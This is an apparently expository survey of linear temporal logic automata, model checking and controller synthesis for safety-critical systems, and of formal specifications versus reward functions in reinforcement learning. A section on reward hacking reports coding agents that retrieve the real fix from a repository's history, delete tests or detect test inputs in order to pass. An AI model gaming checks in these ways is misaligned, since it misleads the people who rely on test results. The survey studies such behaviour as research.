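No construction can avoid the second exponential. Sickert and colleagues prove this with a formula of length O(n²) that describes an infinite sequence of rounds. In each round, the trace contains some n-bit words and then repeats one of them. A nondeterministic automaton can guess at the start of the round which word will be repeated and remember only that one, but a deterministic automaton has to remember the set of words seen so far. There are 2ⁿ words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is more than four billion for n = 5. A limit-deterministic automaton can't avoid this blowup either, because the rounds continue after it has made its last guess.

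Typical formulas yield much smaller automata. When Sickert and colleagues tested several programs on two fairness constraints, (GF a₁ ∨ FG b₁) ∧ (GF a₂ ∨ FG b₂), ltl2dstar, a translator based on Safra's construction, produced 4,385 states and their own program produced 5. With three constraints, ltl2dstar ran out of time or memory, while their program needed 9 states. On a collection of 359 formulas, ltl2dstar produced 382,350 states in total and the new program 9,518, excluding one formula on which ltl2dstar ran out of time or memory and two on which the new program did. Much of the reduction comes from avoiding Safra's construction rather than from giving up full determinism, since Rabinizer, which translates directly to deterministic Rabin automata, needed only 10,616 states. On some formulas, ltl2dstar produced the smallest automaton.

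Smaller automata can also save a lot of analysis time. Sickert and Křetínský computed the lowest probability that each process reaches a given state infinitely often in a randomised mutual exclusion protocol with four processes. Their tool, which uses limit-deterministic automata, took about a second, while PRISM, the most widely used probabilistic model checker, took 3,552 seconds with its built-in translator. The new tool had no such advantage on simple reachability formulas.

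### Which automata are good for MDPs

Limit-determinism alone doesn't guarantee correct probabilities. The coin-toss automaton is limit-deterministic, because it makes a single guess and is deterministic afterwards, yet it gives 1/2 instead of 1. Limit-deterministic automata can still show whether a probability is above zero. There are only countably many ways to reach the accepting part in finitely many steps, so if the acceptable traces together have positive probability, at least one of these ways succeeds with positive probability. An engineer can therefore confirm that a system satisfies φ with probability 1 by checking that ¬φ has probability 0. This was the original use of limit-deterministic automata, in work by Vardi and later by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis.

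The automata of Sickert and colleagues give correct probabilities because they can delay their guess until it is safe, whereas the coin-toss automaton has to guess at step 0. Suppose the robot's position estimate is accurate half the time until the robot finds a landmark, and always accurate afterwards. The robot has a 1/10 chance of finding a landmark at each step, so it eventually finds one with probability 1, and FG k also has probability 1. The policy for the product can wait in the initial part until the robot has found a landmark and then jump, so it too succeeds with probability 1.

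The general proof works in the same way. Under a fixed policy with finite memory, a finite system almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Inside this set, every subformula "always ψ" has probability 0 or 1. If ψ fails within some number of steps from one of these states with probability ε > 0, the system returns to that state infinitely often, and the chance that ψ has not failed after k such visits is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0. The correct guess is therefore settled once the system is in the set. The automaton can wait in its initial part until then without losing an acceptable trace, and the correct jump then loses none either, except with probability zero. Sickert and colleagues note that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's older automata also give correct probabilities if their initial part is made deterministic.

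Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the syntactic satisfaction probability equals the semantic one. This definition covers deterministic automata and the limit-deterministic automata just described, as well as some automata that never become deterministic. They also construct "slim" automata, which have at most two possible moves for each state and label, for use in reinforcement learning, where the learner has to find the right moves by trial and error. A limit-deterministic automaton built from an ordinary Büchi automaton may have exponentially many jumps, and a learner that takes a wrong one cannot go back.

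Schewe and colleagues give an exponential-time procedure for testing whether an arbitrary automaton has this property, and prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. They also show that the weaker condition can allow much smaller automata, with a family of good-for-MDPs automata that have n + 2 states each, while any equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) reduces the number of states further by adapting a minimisation method from automata for games.

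None of this is enough against an opponent. Suppose the opponent controls p and the specification is FG p. The opponent can keep p true until the automaton jumps to "settled", then immediately make it false once. Every trace this produces satisfies FG p, but the automaton never accepts. Games need automata that can resolve each guess from the past alone, whatever follows. These are called good for games, and deterministic parity automata are the standard choice. In *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata*, Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) obtain them without Safra's trees by tracking all the possible jumps of a limit-deterministic automaton at once, ranked in a fixed order. An even colour signals progress by one of the resulting runs, and an odd colour signals that a run has died or merged with a higher-ranked one. The whole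 translation from LTL remains double exponential. Strix, a program that uses it to construct controllers, has won all the LTL tracks of the field's synthesis competition.

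## Checking and constructing safety-critical designs against a specification

Software can use a suitable automaton for a requirement to search a design for violations, compute the highest probability of satisfying the requirement, construct a controller, or monitor and correct a running system.

### Searching a design for a counterexample

A design satisfies a formula φ if none of its traces satisfies ¬φ, so a model checker only has to look for one trace that does. It translates ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, combines this automaton with the design, and searches the result for a reachable accepting state that lies on a loop. Negating the formula before translating it adds only one symbol and avoids having to complement the automaton for φ, which could make it exponentially larger.

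The negation of the robot's requirement is F h ∨ F(a ∧ G¬s), which means that the robot enters the hazard zone at some point or that some alarm never gets its inspection. The automaton needs three states:

- Watching (start): it can stay here on any label. It can move to "hazard found" on a label with h. On a label with a but not s, it can guess that no inspection will follow and move to "unanswered".
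- Hazard found (accepting): it stays here forever.
- Unanswered (accepting): it stays here until it reads s, then gets stuck.

If the design allows only the detour, it has five states, and its combination with the automaton has eight reachable pairs. The three accepting pairs have the automaton in "unanswered" and the robot on leg two, on leg three or at the alarm site. None lies on a loop, because the automaton gets stuck as soon as the robot inspects the site. The design therefore satisfies the requirement.

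Suppose the robot's wheels can jam on leg two. The pair of leg two and "unanswered" then leads back to itself, and the model checker reports a counterexample in which the robot goes from the dock to leg one and then stays on leg two forever. Every counterexample has this form, a finite path followed by a repeating loop, so an engineer can replay it step by step. A design that allows the shortcut has a different counterexample, in which the robot goes from the dock into the hazard zone and takes the detour from then on.

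The search takes time proportional to the number of pairs, but a real design can have too many states to list. A design with n yes-or-no variables has up to 2ⁿ states. Symbolic model checkers instead represent sets of states as formulas. Some use binary decision diagrams, and others use IC3, an algorithm that rules out groups of states from which the system could reach a violation.

### Model checking in aviation

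In NextGen, a planned air traffic control system for the United States, software on the ground and on board would share the job of keeping aircraft apart. Researchers used LTL to check one concept for such a system. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* reports that two counterexamples revealed unexpected behaviour and led the system's engineers to change the design.

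Gario, Cimatti and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking at Scale*, compared many designs for NASA. The designs differed in six respects, including who keeps the self-separating aircraft apart, how much information the aircraft share, and which aircraft must give way. These choices allow 20,250 combinations. The researchers worked with NASA's experts to select the 1,620 most relevant, and analysed all of them.

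The main property was that two aircraft never come too close, an event controllers call a loss of separation. Stronger versions ruled out predicted conflicts at three time horizons, and other properties required every conflict to be detected. Each design had 346 properties, most of them checks on the model itself. The models had 10¹⁰⁷ states on average, yet verifying the LTL properties took only about five minutes per design. To build so many models, the researchers wrote each component once, described what it must do in an LTL contract, and used software to assemble the components into each design.

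Most of the designs kept aircraft apart. The analysis also reproduced two known problems and found a new one, which arises when a self-separating aircraft hands responsibility for its separation to the ground. The other aircraft don't know about the handover and still expect that aircraft to manoeuvre. Every design that allowed the handover could lose separation, except those in which the researchers had assumed that self-separating aircraft always resolve their conflicts. The researchers proposed either announcing the handover to the other aircraft or having the ground software take into account what those aircraft expect.

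*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) studies a single system in more depth. AIR6110 is a document from the standards body SAE that uses informal methods to develop the wheel brakes of a hypothetical airliner through four successive designs. The brakes act on eight wheels, and from the second design on they have a main hydraulic circuit, a backup circuit and an accumulator that stores pressure for emergencies.

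The researchers formalised five safety requirements, such as "never inadvertent wheel braking with all wheels locked", and broke them down into contracts for the components. For a valve that passes on pressure when it gets an electrical or mechanical command, the contract is

G(((electrical ∨ mechanical) ∧ pressure in > 0) ↔ pressure out > 0)

The final design has 167 state variables and 142 contracts, which give 304 LTL properties. Checking it as a whole took 3,430 seconds with decision diagrams and 159 seconds with IC3. Checking each component against its contract, and then checking that the contracts together imply the requirements, took 31 seconds. For the simplest design, however, the contract-based check took 1,428 seconds and IC3 took 57.

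The most important finding was that a fault in the second design's accumulator can apply the brakes without a command, because the accumulator sits downstream of the valve that switches between the two circuits. AIR6110 reports this problem only for the third design. By then, its engineers had already studied the cost and maintenance of the second. Bozzano and colleagues added a fifth design, a corrected version of the second, to show that model checking could have caught the mistake a stage earlier.

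### Computing the best probability

Ordinary model checking rejects any design in which the robot might take the shortcut, however small the risk. Probabilistic model checking measures the risk instead. It works on the product of the MDP and an automaton for the requirement itself, which must be deterministic or otherwise give correct probabilities. Sickert and Křetínský describe the standard algorithm in three steps:

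1. Construct the product.
2. Find its maximal end components and determine which of them are winning.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching a winning one.

An end component is a set of states, each with at least one permitted action, such that the permitted actions never lead out of the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. A policy can therefore stay inside forever and visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it, and it is winning for a Büchi condition if it contains an accepting state. It is enough to consider end components because, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form one with probability 1.

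The robot's product has 13 reachable pairs and two maximal end components:

- The detour loop contains four pairs (the three legs and the alarm site), with the detour as the only permitted action at the site. The automaton returns to its accepting state "nothing pending" after every inspection, so this component is winning.
- The other contains the six pairs in which the automaton has already recorded a hazard. Both routes are permitted, but none of the pairs is accepting.

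The shortcut can't belong to the first component, because 1% of the time it leads to the second, and no path leads back.

For the third step, let x(z) be the highest probability of reaching a winning component from pair z. It is 1 inside a winning component and 0 wherever no winning component is reachable. Everywhere else, x(z) is the highest value of any action, where an action's value is the average of x over the next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. At the dock, the detour gives 1. The shortcut gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, because a robot that gets through safely can take the detour from then on. The maximum is 1, so the best policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

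To evaluate the policy that always takes the shortcut, one removes the detour from the model and repeats the calculation. In the only remaining end component, a hazard has already occurred, so the satisfaction probability is 0. In the full product, this policy passes through the winning component as it keeps returning to the alarm site, but these visits do not raise the probability because the policy leaves the component each time.

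Sickert and Křetínský found that, for automata that guess once, the product needs the guessing moves only inside end components, where a policy can wait without lowering its chance of satisfying the specification. Leaving them out elsewhere keeps the product smaller.

### Constructing a controller as a game

Reactive synthesis constructs a design from a specification instead of checking an existing one. The engineer supplies a formula and says which propositions the environment controls and which the system controls, and an algorithm looks for a controller. Alonzo Church posed this problem, and Büchi and Landweber later solved it by treating it as an infinite game.

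At each step the environment chooses the inputs and then the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula, and the formula is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Realisability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only one satisfying trace, because the environment may not choose the inputs that trace needs. Wolper and Emerson nevertheless concluded around 1981 that the two were equivalent, as Pnueli recounts in *Synthesis of Designs* (2006).

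For example, suppose the robot must answer every alarm but must not inspect anything before an operator gives clearance. These requirements are satisfiable, since the operator might give clearance, but not realisable, since the operator might never give it while an alarm waits. If the engineer adds the assumption F o, that clearance eventually comes, the robot can meet both requirements by waiting for clearance and then answering the alarms.

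To solve the game for a general LTL formula, a program first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, such as a parity automaton. The two players' moves determine the automaton's transitions. The program then computes the winning region, which is the set of positions from which the system can force acceptance. If the initial position is in this region, the winning strategy is a controller with finite memory.

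Realisability for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so some formulas take time doubly exponential in their length whatever the algorithm. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that this result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopeless and kept many engineers from trying it. They use the restricted form GR(1), in which the liveness conditions make up the implication

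(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

The controller for such a formula steers the system toward a state where q₁ holds, then one where q₂ holds, and so on, starting again after qₙ. It may fail to reach a goal only if some assumption pᵢ becomes permanently false. The algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² operations on sets of states, where N is the number of states. This is much less computation than the general problem requires, but N still doubles with every added Boolean variable.

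Many formulas that don't look like GR(1) can be rewritten to fit. For example, adding one bit that records whether an alarm is waiting turns the robot's response formula G(a → F s) into the requirement that, infinitely often, no alarm is waiting. However, GR(1) cannot express strong fairness assumptions, such as the one about gaps in the forklift traffic.

### A bus arbiter built from its specification

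Bloem and colleagues tried the method on part of ARM's AMBA bus, a widely used standard for computer chips. Up to 16 components, called masters, share the bus, and a circuit called the arbiter decides which of them may use it. The specification has 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees. One assumption is that the bus is ready infinitely often, and one guarantee is that each master infinitely often either has the bus or isn't requesting it. Other guarantees prevent the arbiter from interrupting certain transfers or granting the bus to a master that hasn't requested it, unless that master is the default one.

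The program produced a working arbiter that serves the masters in turn. Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Each extra master adds three yes-or-no signals (request, lock and grant), which multiplies the number of possible states by at least eight. The circuit also grew quickly, and for 10 masters it was about a hundred times as large as a hand-written one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters.

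Much of this cost came from how the researchers had written the specification. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, rewrote an earlier version of it. They included a signal for the type of transfer, which that version had left out, and removed helper signals that this made redundant. Their specification has more assumptions (9) and slightly more guarantees (12), but it gave much better results:

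| | Earlier specification, 10 masters | New specification, 10 masters | New specification, 16 masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis time | 18,789 s | 630 s | 3,630 s |
| Logic gates | 45,912 | 2,825 | 6,056 |

The extra assumptions probably help because they rule out inputs that the arbiter would otherwise have to handle. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) revisits the arbiter and reports that efficient synthesis depends on reordering the decision diagrams while the program constructs the strategy.

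### Watching and correcting a running system

A monitor needs only the labels as they arrive, not a model of the system. For a safety property, it looks for a bad prefix, a finite sequence of labels that no continuation can turn into an acceptable trace. If a finite automaton can recognise the bad prefixes, as it can for every LTL safety property, the monitor runs that automaton and reports a violation when it accepts. For G¬h, the automaton has two states and moves to the second at the first h. For G(a → F s), the monitor remains inconclusive forever, because an inspection may still follow any earlier alarm, and a new alarm may occur that no inspection follows.

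The robot is already in the hazard zone by the time the monitor reports h. A shield acts earlier, replacing any action that could lead to a violation with a safe one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains that classical shields need a model of at least the environment's safety-relevant dynamics. An algorithm uses this model to compute the winning region of the safety game, and the shield rejects every action that could leave that region. The inspection robot's shield would reject the shortcut, because the robot might stray, and allow only the detour.

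Goodall and Belardinelli's own shield allows some risk. It lets an action through if a backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the probability of a violation below that step's threshold. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most a fixed total, so the robot could take a few shortcuts at 1% each, but not an endless series of them. If the shield has the exact transition probabilities, its guarantee holds from the start of training. Goodall and Belardinelli also give versions that estimate the risk from experience in an unknown environment. In experiments with small finite environments, the results matched the theory. With larger neural networks, the shield reliably reduced violations but did not rule them out. This is one of the newest uses of such specifications and has so far been tried only in experiments.

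A shield that only rejects actions cannot enforce liveness, because no finite stretch of behaviour violates a liveness requirement. If a robot must eventually reach an alarm but may wait at a junction on the way, only waiting forever violates the requirement. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) therefore remove unsafe moves to enforce only the safety part of each objective, then plan for the liveness part using the remaining moves.

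With a known model, a shield can enforce more if it also makes the system take certain moves. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields for any omega-regular objective, based on strategy templates. A template lists moves that the system must never take, moves that it may take only finitely often, and "live groups" of moves. If the system keeps returning to a state where a live group starts, it must take some move from that group infinitely often (*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, 2026). For the waiting robot, the live group would contain the move out of the junction. The template doesn't fix when the robot must drive on, so a shield has to decide how long to let it wait. The engineer can also set a deadline for inspections, which turns the duty to inspect into a safety property that an ordinary shield can enforce.

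### A verified model is not the built system

A common objection to all these methods, except plain monitoring, is that they prove something about a model, while the thing that can crash is the built system. The objection is correct, and each of the three case studies left out a good deal:

| Study | Left outside the model |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control (Gario and colleagues) | Exact positions, conflicts among more than four aircraft, multiple ground controllers |
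| Wheel brakes (Bozzano and colleagues) | Exact pressures and wheel speeds, backflow in the pipes, the accumulator running empty, delays in most components, the phase of flight |
| Bus arbiter (Bloem and colleagues) | Electrical behaviour and exact timing, transfers in bursts of 8 or 16, transfers that a device interrupts and resumes later |

A proof about the model also holds for the built system if, despite the model's omissions, every trace of the system is also a trace of the model. Checking the model may then produce false alarms, but it will not miss a violation. Giving the accumulator an endless supply of pressure breaks this condition, because a real accumulator can run empty and the model has no trace in which this happens. A proof that the model never loses its brakes would therefore not rule out brake loss from an empty accumulator.

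Both aviation studies dealt with component failures by adding them to the model. Bozzano and colleagues defined 33 ways in which components of the later brake designs can fail, such as a valve sticking open, and used software to insert them throughout the model. Most requirements can be violated once faults are included, so they computed the smallest combinations of faults that lead to each violation, rather than only checking whether one was possible. Of the 3,150 computations they started, 61 ran out of time. In the final design, no single modelled fault disables all the brakes, but six pairs of faults do. Using failure probabilities for the components, they calculated that the probability of losing all the brakes is at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is a lower bound because the search didn't finish.

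This figure also assumes that faults are independent, but the final design puts both control units in one box, where one event could destroy both. The researchers left this risk for later work.

Gario and colleagues modelled 95 faults and found that the designs depend much more on the link between aircraft and the ground than on the aircraft's broadcasts to each other. More than 800 designs kept the probability of losing separation below 1 in 10,000 when the broadcast network was very unreliable and the ground link was reliable, but fewer than 100 did when the reliabilities were reversed.

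They also tested the models themselves. A model in which aircraft can never come close would trivially satisfy "never lose separation". So they first removed the software that keeps aircraft apart and checked that conflicts could then occur and be resolved, and they checked that every modelled fault could happen. NASA's system designers validated the results. The rediscovery of two known problems is some evidence that the models contain what matters, but it gives no evidence about problems that depend on the details left out.

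Brake specialists had to help build the brake model because AIR6110 leaves out information that its readers are expected to know. According to FBK, the Italian research institute that carried out the study with Boeing, Boeing funded the work to find out whether such methods could improve its design process and support certification. Nobody could compare the model with a real brake, since the aircraft is hypothetical. The study is therefore good evidence that model checking finds design errors early, but not that a particular brake is safe.

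Synthesis narrows the gap between model and system because it produces the circuit itself, so nobody has to implement a verified model by hand. The environment is still a model, however, and Bloem and colleagues warn that their controller may behave arbitrarily once an assumption about the environment fails. They also ran the arbiter with hand-written masters and other bus devices, and it worked without problems.

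Monitoring can cover some of what remains, because a monitor reads the labels of the system that was built. It can check the assumptions behind a proof as well as the requirement. The proof for the inspection robot relies on the detour never passing through the hazard zone and always taking four steps. Both assumptions are safety properties, so a monitor can report the first trip on which either fails, provided that the sensors that produce the labels work.

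## Formal specifications compared with hand-designed reward functions

Model checkers, synthesis tools and monitors all start from a formula, but a reinforcement learner usually starts from a hand-written reward function. It maximises total reward whether or not the resulting behaviour is what the designer intended. The argument for using formulas here too is that designers usually know what behaviour they want, but a reward function forces them to guess numbers. Whether those numbers produce the intended behaviour depends on the discount factor and on details of the environment, and a learner tends to find any gap between the two. A formula states the behaviour directly, so the designer doesn't have to guess numbers.

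### Guessing a penalty for the robot

For the inspection robot, a natural reward function gives 1 for each inspection and subtracts a penalty P if the robot enters the hazard zone, which also ends the run. The robot's requirement does not indicate how large P should be. Such penalties are hard to set in general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

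Suppose the robot pays the penalty at the step when the inspection would have taken place. On the detour it earns 1 every four steps, so with discount factor γ the value of always taking the detour is

V = γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴)

On the shortcut, two steps later, the robot has either earned 1 and faces the same choice again (99%) or paid P and finished its run (1%). The value W of always taking the shortcut therefore satisfies

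W = 0.99γ²(1 + W) − 0.01γ²P

The two values are equal when

P = (99 − 100γ²)/(1 − γ⁴)

The shortcut is the better policy for any smaller penalty. The table gives this threshold for three discount factors, and for a plant where the detour takes six steps instead of four.

| Discount factor | Penalty needed, four-step detour | Penalty needed, six-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 52 | about 71 |
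| 0.99 | about 25 | about 50 |
| 0.995 | none | about 33 |

The threshold falls as the discount factor rises because the robot loses all its future inspections when the run ends, and these count for more. A designer who tests P = 30 at a discount factor of 0.99 gets a robot that takes the detour. If a colleague later lowers the discount factor to 0.9 to speed up learning, the best policy is to take the shortcut on every trip. With P = 60 and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot takes the detour, but it switches to the shortcut if building work adds two steps to the detour. Applying the penalty one step earlier, when the robot enters the hazard zone, lowers the threshold from 52 to 47.

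Under the formula G¬h ∧ G(a → F s), the detour has satisfaction probability 1, and any policy that might take the shortcut has a lower probability. This comparison does not depend on a penalty, a discount factor, or the length of the detour, so the detour would still rank higher if it took 600 steps. That is what "never enter the hazard zone" means, though some plant managers who say it would disagree.

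One way to fix the reward function is to raise the discount factor, since at 0.995 the robot needs no penalty. Kazemi and colleagues argue that learning becomes slow and unstable as the discount factor approaches 1, and that the value needed to get the best long-run behaviour depends on the environment's dynamics, which are unknown during learning.

The other option is to make the penalty very large. In this model any P above 99 is enough at every discount factor, because the average reward from a shortcut is then negative. But suppose the detour also carries a 0.1% risk on each trip, and the robot may stay parked at the dock and earn nothing. If P is above 999, the best policy is to stay parked forever. The designer therefore has to choose a number between 99 and 999, which is easy if both risks are known. It is harder when the risks are unknown and more outcomes need a reward or penalty.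 For a self-driving car, these include travel time, fuel, wear, traffic law, passenger comfort and the safety of other road users.

### What people write when they design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, design a reward function. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

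Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy fails at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. The usual cause was that people ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Most participants (83%) ranked the situations this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

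Booth and colleagues also trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The interaction between reward and discount factor therefore also occurs outside the robot example.

The study is weaker evidence against reward functions in general than these figures suggest. A very simple reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, expresses the task exactly, and every algorithm offered in the study could learn from it. But 97% of participants added further rewards as hints, a practice known as reward shaping. This caused many of the errors, which the standard textbook advice to reward only the outcome would have prevented. The study also covers only one toy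 task.

The same problem appears in published work on autonomous driving, where mistakes can kill. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher total.

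They then calculated the crash rate below which driving scores better than staying parked. This threshold is the risk the reward function accepts. For the inspection robot, with 0 for staying parked, 1 for an inspection and −P for the hazard zone, the threshold is 1/(1 + P) per trip. A penalty of 60 therefore sets it at one entry into the hazard zone in every 61 trips, which is probably more than a designer who picked 60 had in mind. All nine driving rewards have thresholds above Knox and colleagues' estimated crash rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the lowest is about 2,000 times that rate.

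Some of this has an innocent explanation. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A mild crash penalty can also be deliberate, because an agent that crashes constantly early in training may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But the groups that designed these reward functions don't seem to have planned this. All eight that described their method had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory.

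None of this shows that people do better with formulas, since neither study asked anyone to write one. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) makes the closest comparison. Fifteen people, most with no training in AI, watched videos of simple robot tasks and tried to specify each task both as a goal (a list of facts that must be true at the end) and as a table of rewards. They got the rewards right 47% of the time and the goals only 18%, contrary to the usual assumption. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When five new participants saw videos that showed which facts had stopped being true, they got the goals right 73% of the time and the rewards 67%. People did find goals easier, and rewards took them about 80% longer.

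A list of facts that must hold at the end is much less expressive than LTL, which can express the suitcase example as F(holding ∧ F delivered). Rani and colleagues also used only small, deterministic tasks, so nobody had to weigh risks. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that people who can recognise the right behaviour can also state it correctly.

### Learners that exploit the reward

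Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that put collecting reward ahead of every other measure of success. According to Knox and colleagues, a common form of reward hacking is moving in circles to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly. If the inspection robot earned 1 for every visit to an alarm site, it could keep circling one site while an alarm at another went unanswered.

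A well-documented recent case involves language models that write software. Developers build training tasks from real bugs in public projects. They copy the project, reset it to its state before the bug was fixed, and reward the model if its version passes hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that search this environment for the real fix instead of working one out. The fix may still be in the project's stored history, because developers usually copy the whole project before resetting it. Other known tricks are deleting the tests and writing code that recognises the test inputs.

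Reinforcement learning seems to make such behaviour more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with a version of it that had additional reinforcement learning. The exploit rates were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the other version, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison suggestive evidence about one family of models. However, a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* found that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

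*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions that two automatic design programs, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 tasks with robot hands. The robot earned a high reward while failing the task under 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave the learner no useful signal.

These cases support the claim that learners exploit gaps between the reward and the intended outcome, but the coding case doesn't support the further claim that formulas close those gaps. The coding reward already depends only on whether the tests pass, so the formula F(tests pass) would reward the same tricks for passing them without fixing the bug. A formula helps when the designer can state the intended outcome and the labels correctly indicate whether it has occurred. For the robot that circles one site, G(a₂ → F s₂) helps because it is violated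 if an alarm at the second site is never followed by an inspection there.

### What each language can express

Even a designer who makes no mistakes can specify only the objectives that the chosen formalism can express. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 such formalisms. It defines an objective as a ranking of policies, and one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking the other can.

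They show that LTL can rank policies in a discontinuous way that discounted rewards cannot reproduce. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability q on each trip. Its probability of satisfying the formula is 1 if q = 0, and 0 for every q above 0. A small change in q changes the discounted total only slightly, so the total cannot be the same for every q above 0 and higher at q = 0, as the formula's ranking requires. A reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the history and decides which reward the learner gets, has the same limitation because its rewards are also discounted.

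The long-run average reward per step can be discontinuous as well. If entering the hazard zone ends the run, a robot that earns 1 per inspection and has no penalty averages 1/4 on the detour, and 0 for any q above 0. If the robot can instead drive on, one early visit to the hazard zone leaves its average unchanged, because a long-run average is not affected by events that happen only finitely often.

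LTL, in turn, can't express some rankings of policies that a reward function can. Subramani and colleagues show that no formula can put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces exactly one trace, and a formula gives each trace either 1 or 0, so at least two of the three must tie. If the robot has safe routes of four, six and eight steps, a formula with a deadline can separate faster routes from slower ones, but it can't rank all three, whereas a reward of 1 per inspection can.

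Neither LTL nor discounted rewards can express some objectives. For example, an operator may want at least a 90% chance of a clean record and not care about any improvement beyond that. LTL and discounted rewards both score each run and take the average, so if clean runs score higher than the others, a higher chance of a clean record always improves a policy's score. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more classes of task that are hard to capture with ordinary rewards: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do. One modal task requires that a robot always be able to return to its dock, which LTL can't express either.

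Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, action and next state. Their simplest example of a task that no Markov reward captures is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. To see why, suppose the robot may use either route but must choose the same one at the dock and at the alarm site. If a Markov reward makes "detour at both" and "shortcut at both" optimal, then each route is an optimal choice at each place, so a robot that mixes them is optimal too. LTL can state the grid requirement directly as G(left) ∨ G(right) ∨ G(up) ∨ G(down).

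Abel and colleagues also show that if the environment is finite and known, and the designer can list the acceptable policies, an algorithm can find a suitable Markov reward in polynomial time or report that none exists. But that reward may not work elsewhere, because they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. In the robot example, one reward does work in both environments, since a penalty of 100 is suitable for either length of detour.

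Subramani and colleagues show that neither LTL nor discounted reward can replace the other for every task, but their comparison doesn't establish which formalism to use. They consider only memoryless policies, although the best policy for an LTL formula may need memory. They also don't compare how hard the formalisms are to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable.

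### When a reward is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In one sense it is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, if the goal is to follow one particular memoryless policy, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it and −1 for every other action. A reward of 1 for choosing the detour would work for the robot at any discount factor. But the designer must already know the right policy, and the reward would be wrong if the plant moved its hazard zone onto the detour.

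Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what has to be true of a goal for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several finite histories some probability. A Markov reward can represent the preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
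- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

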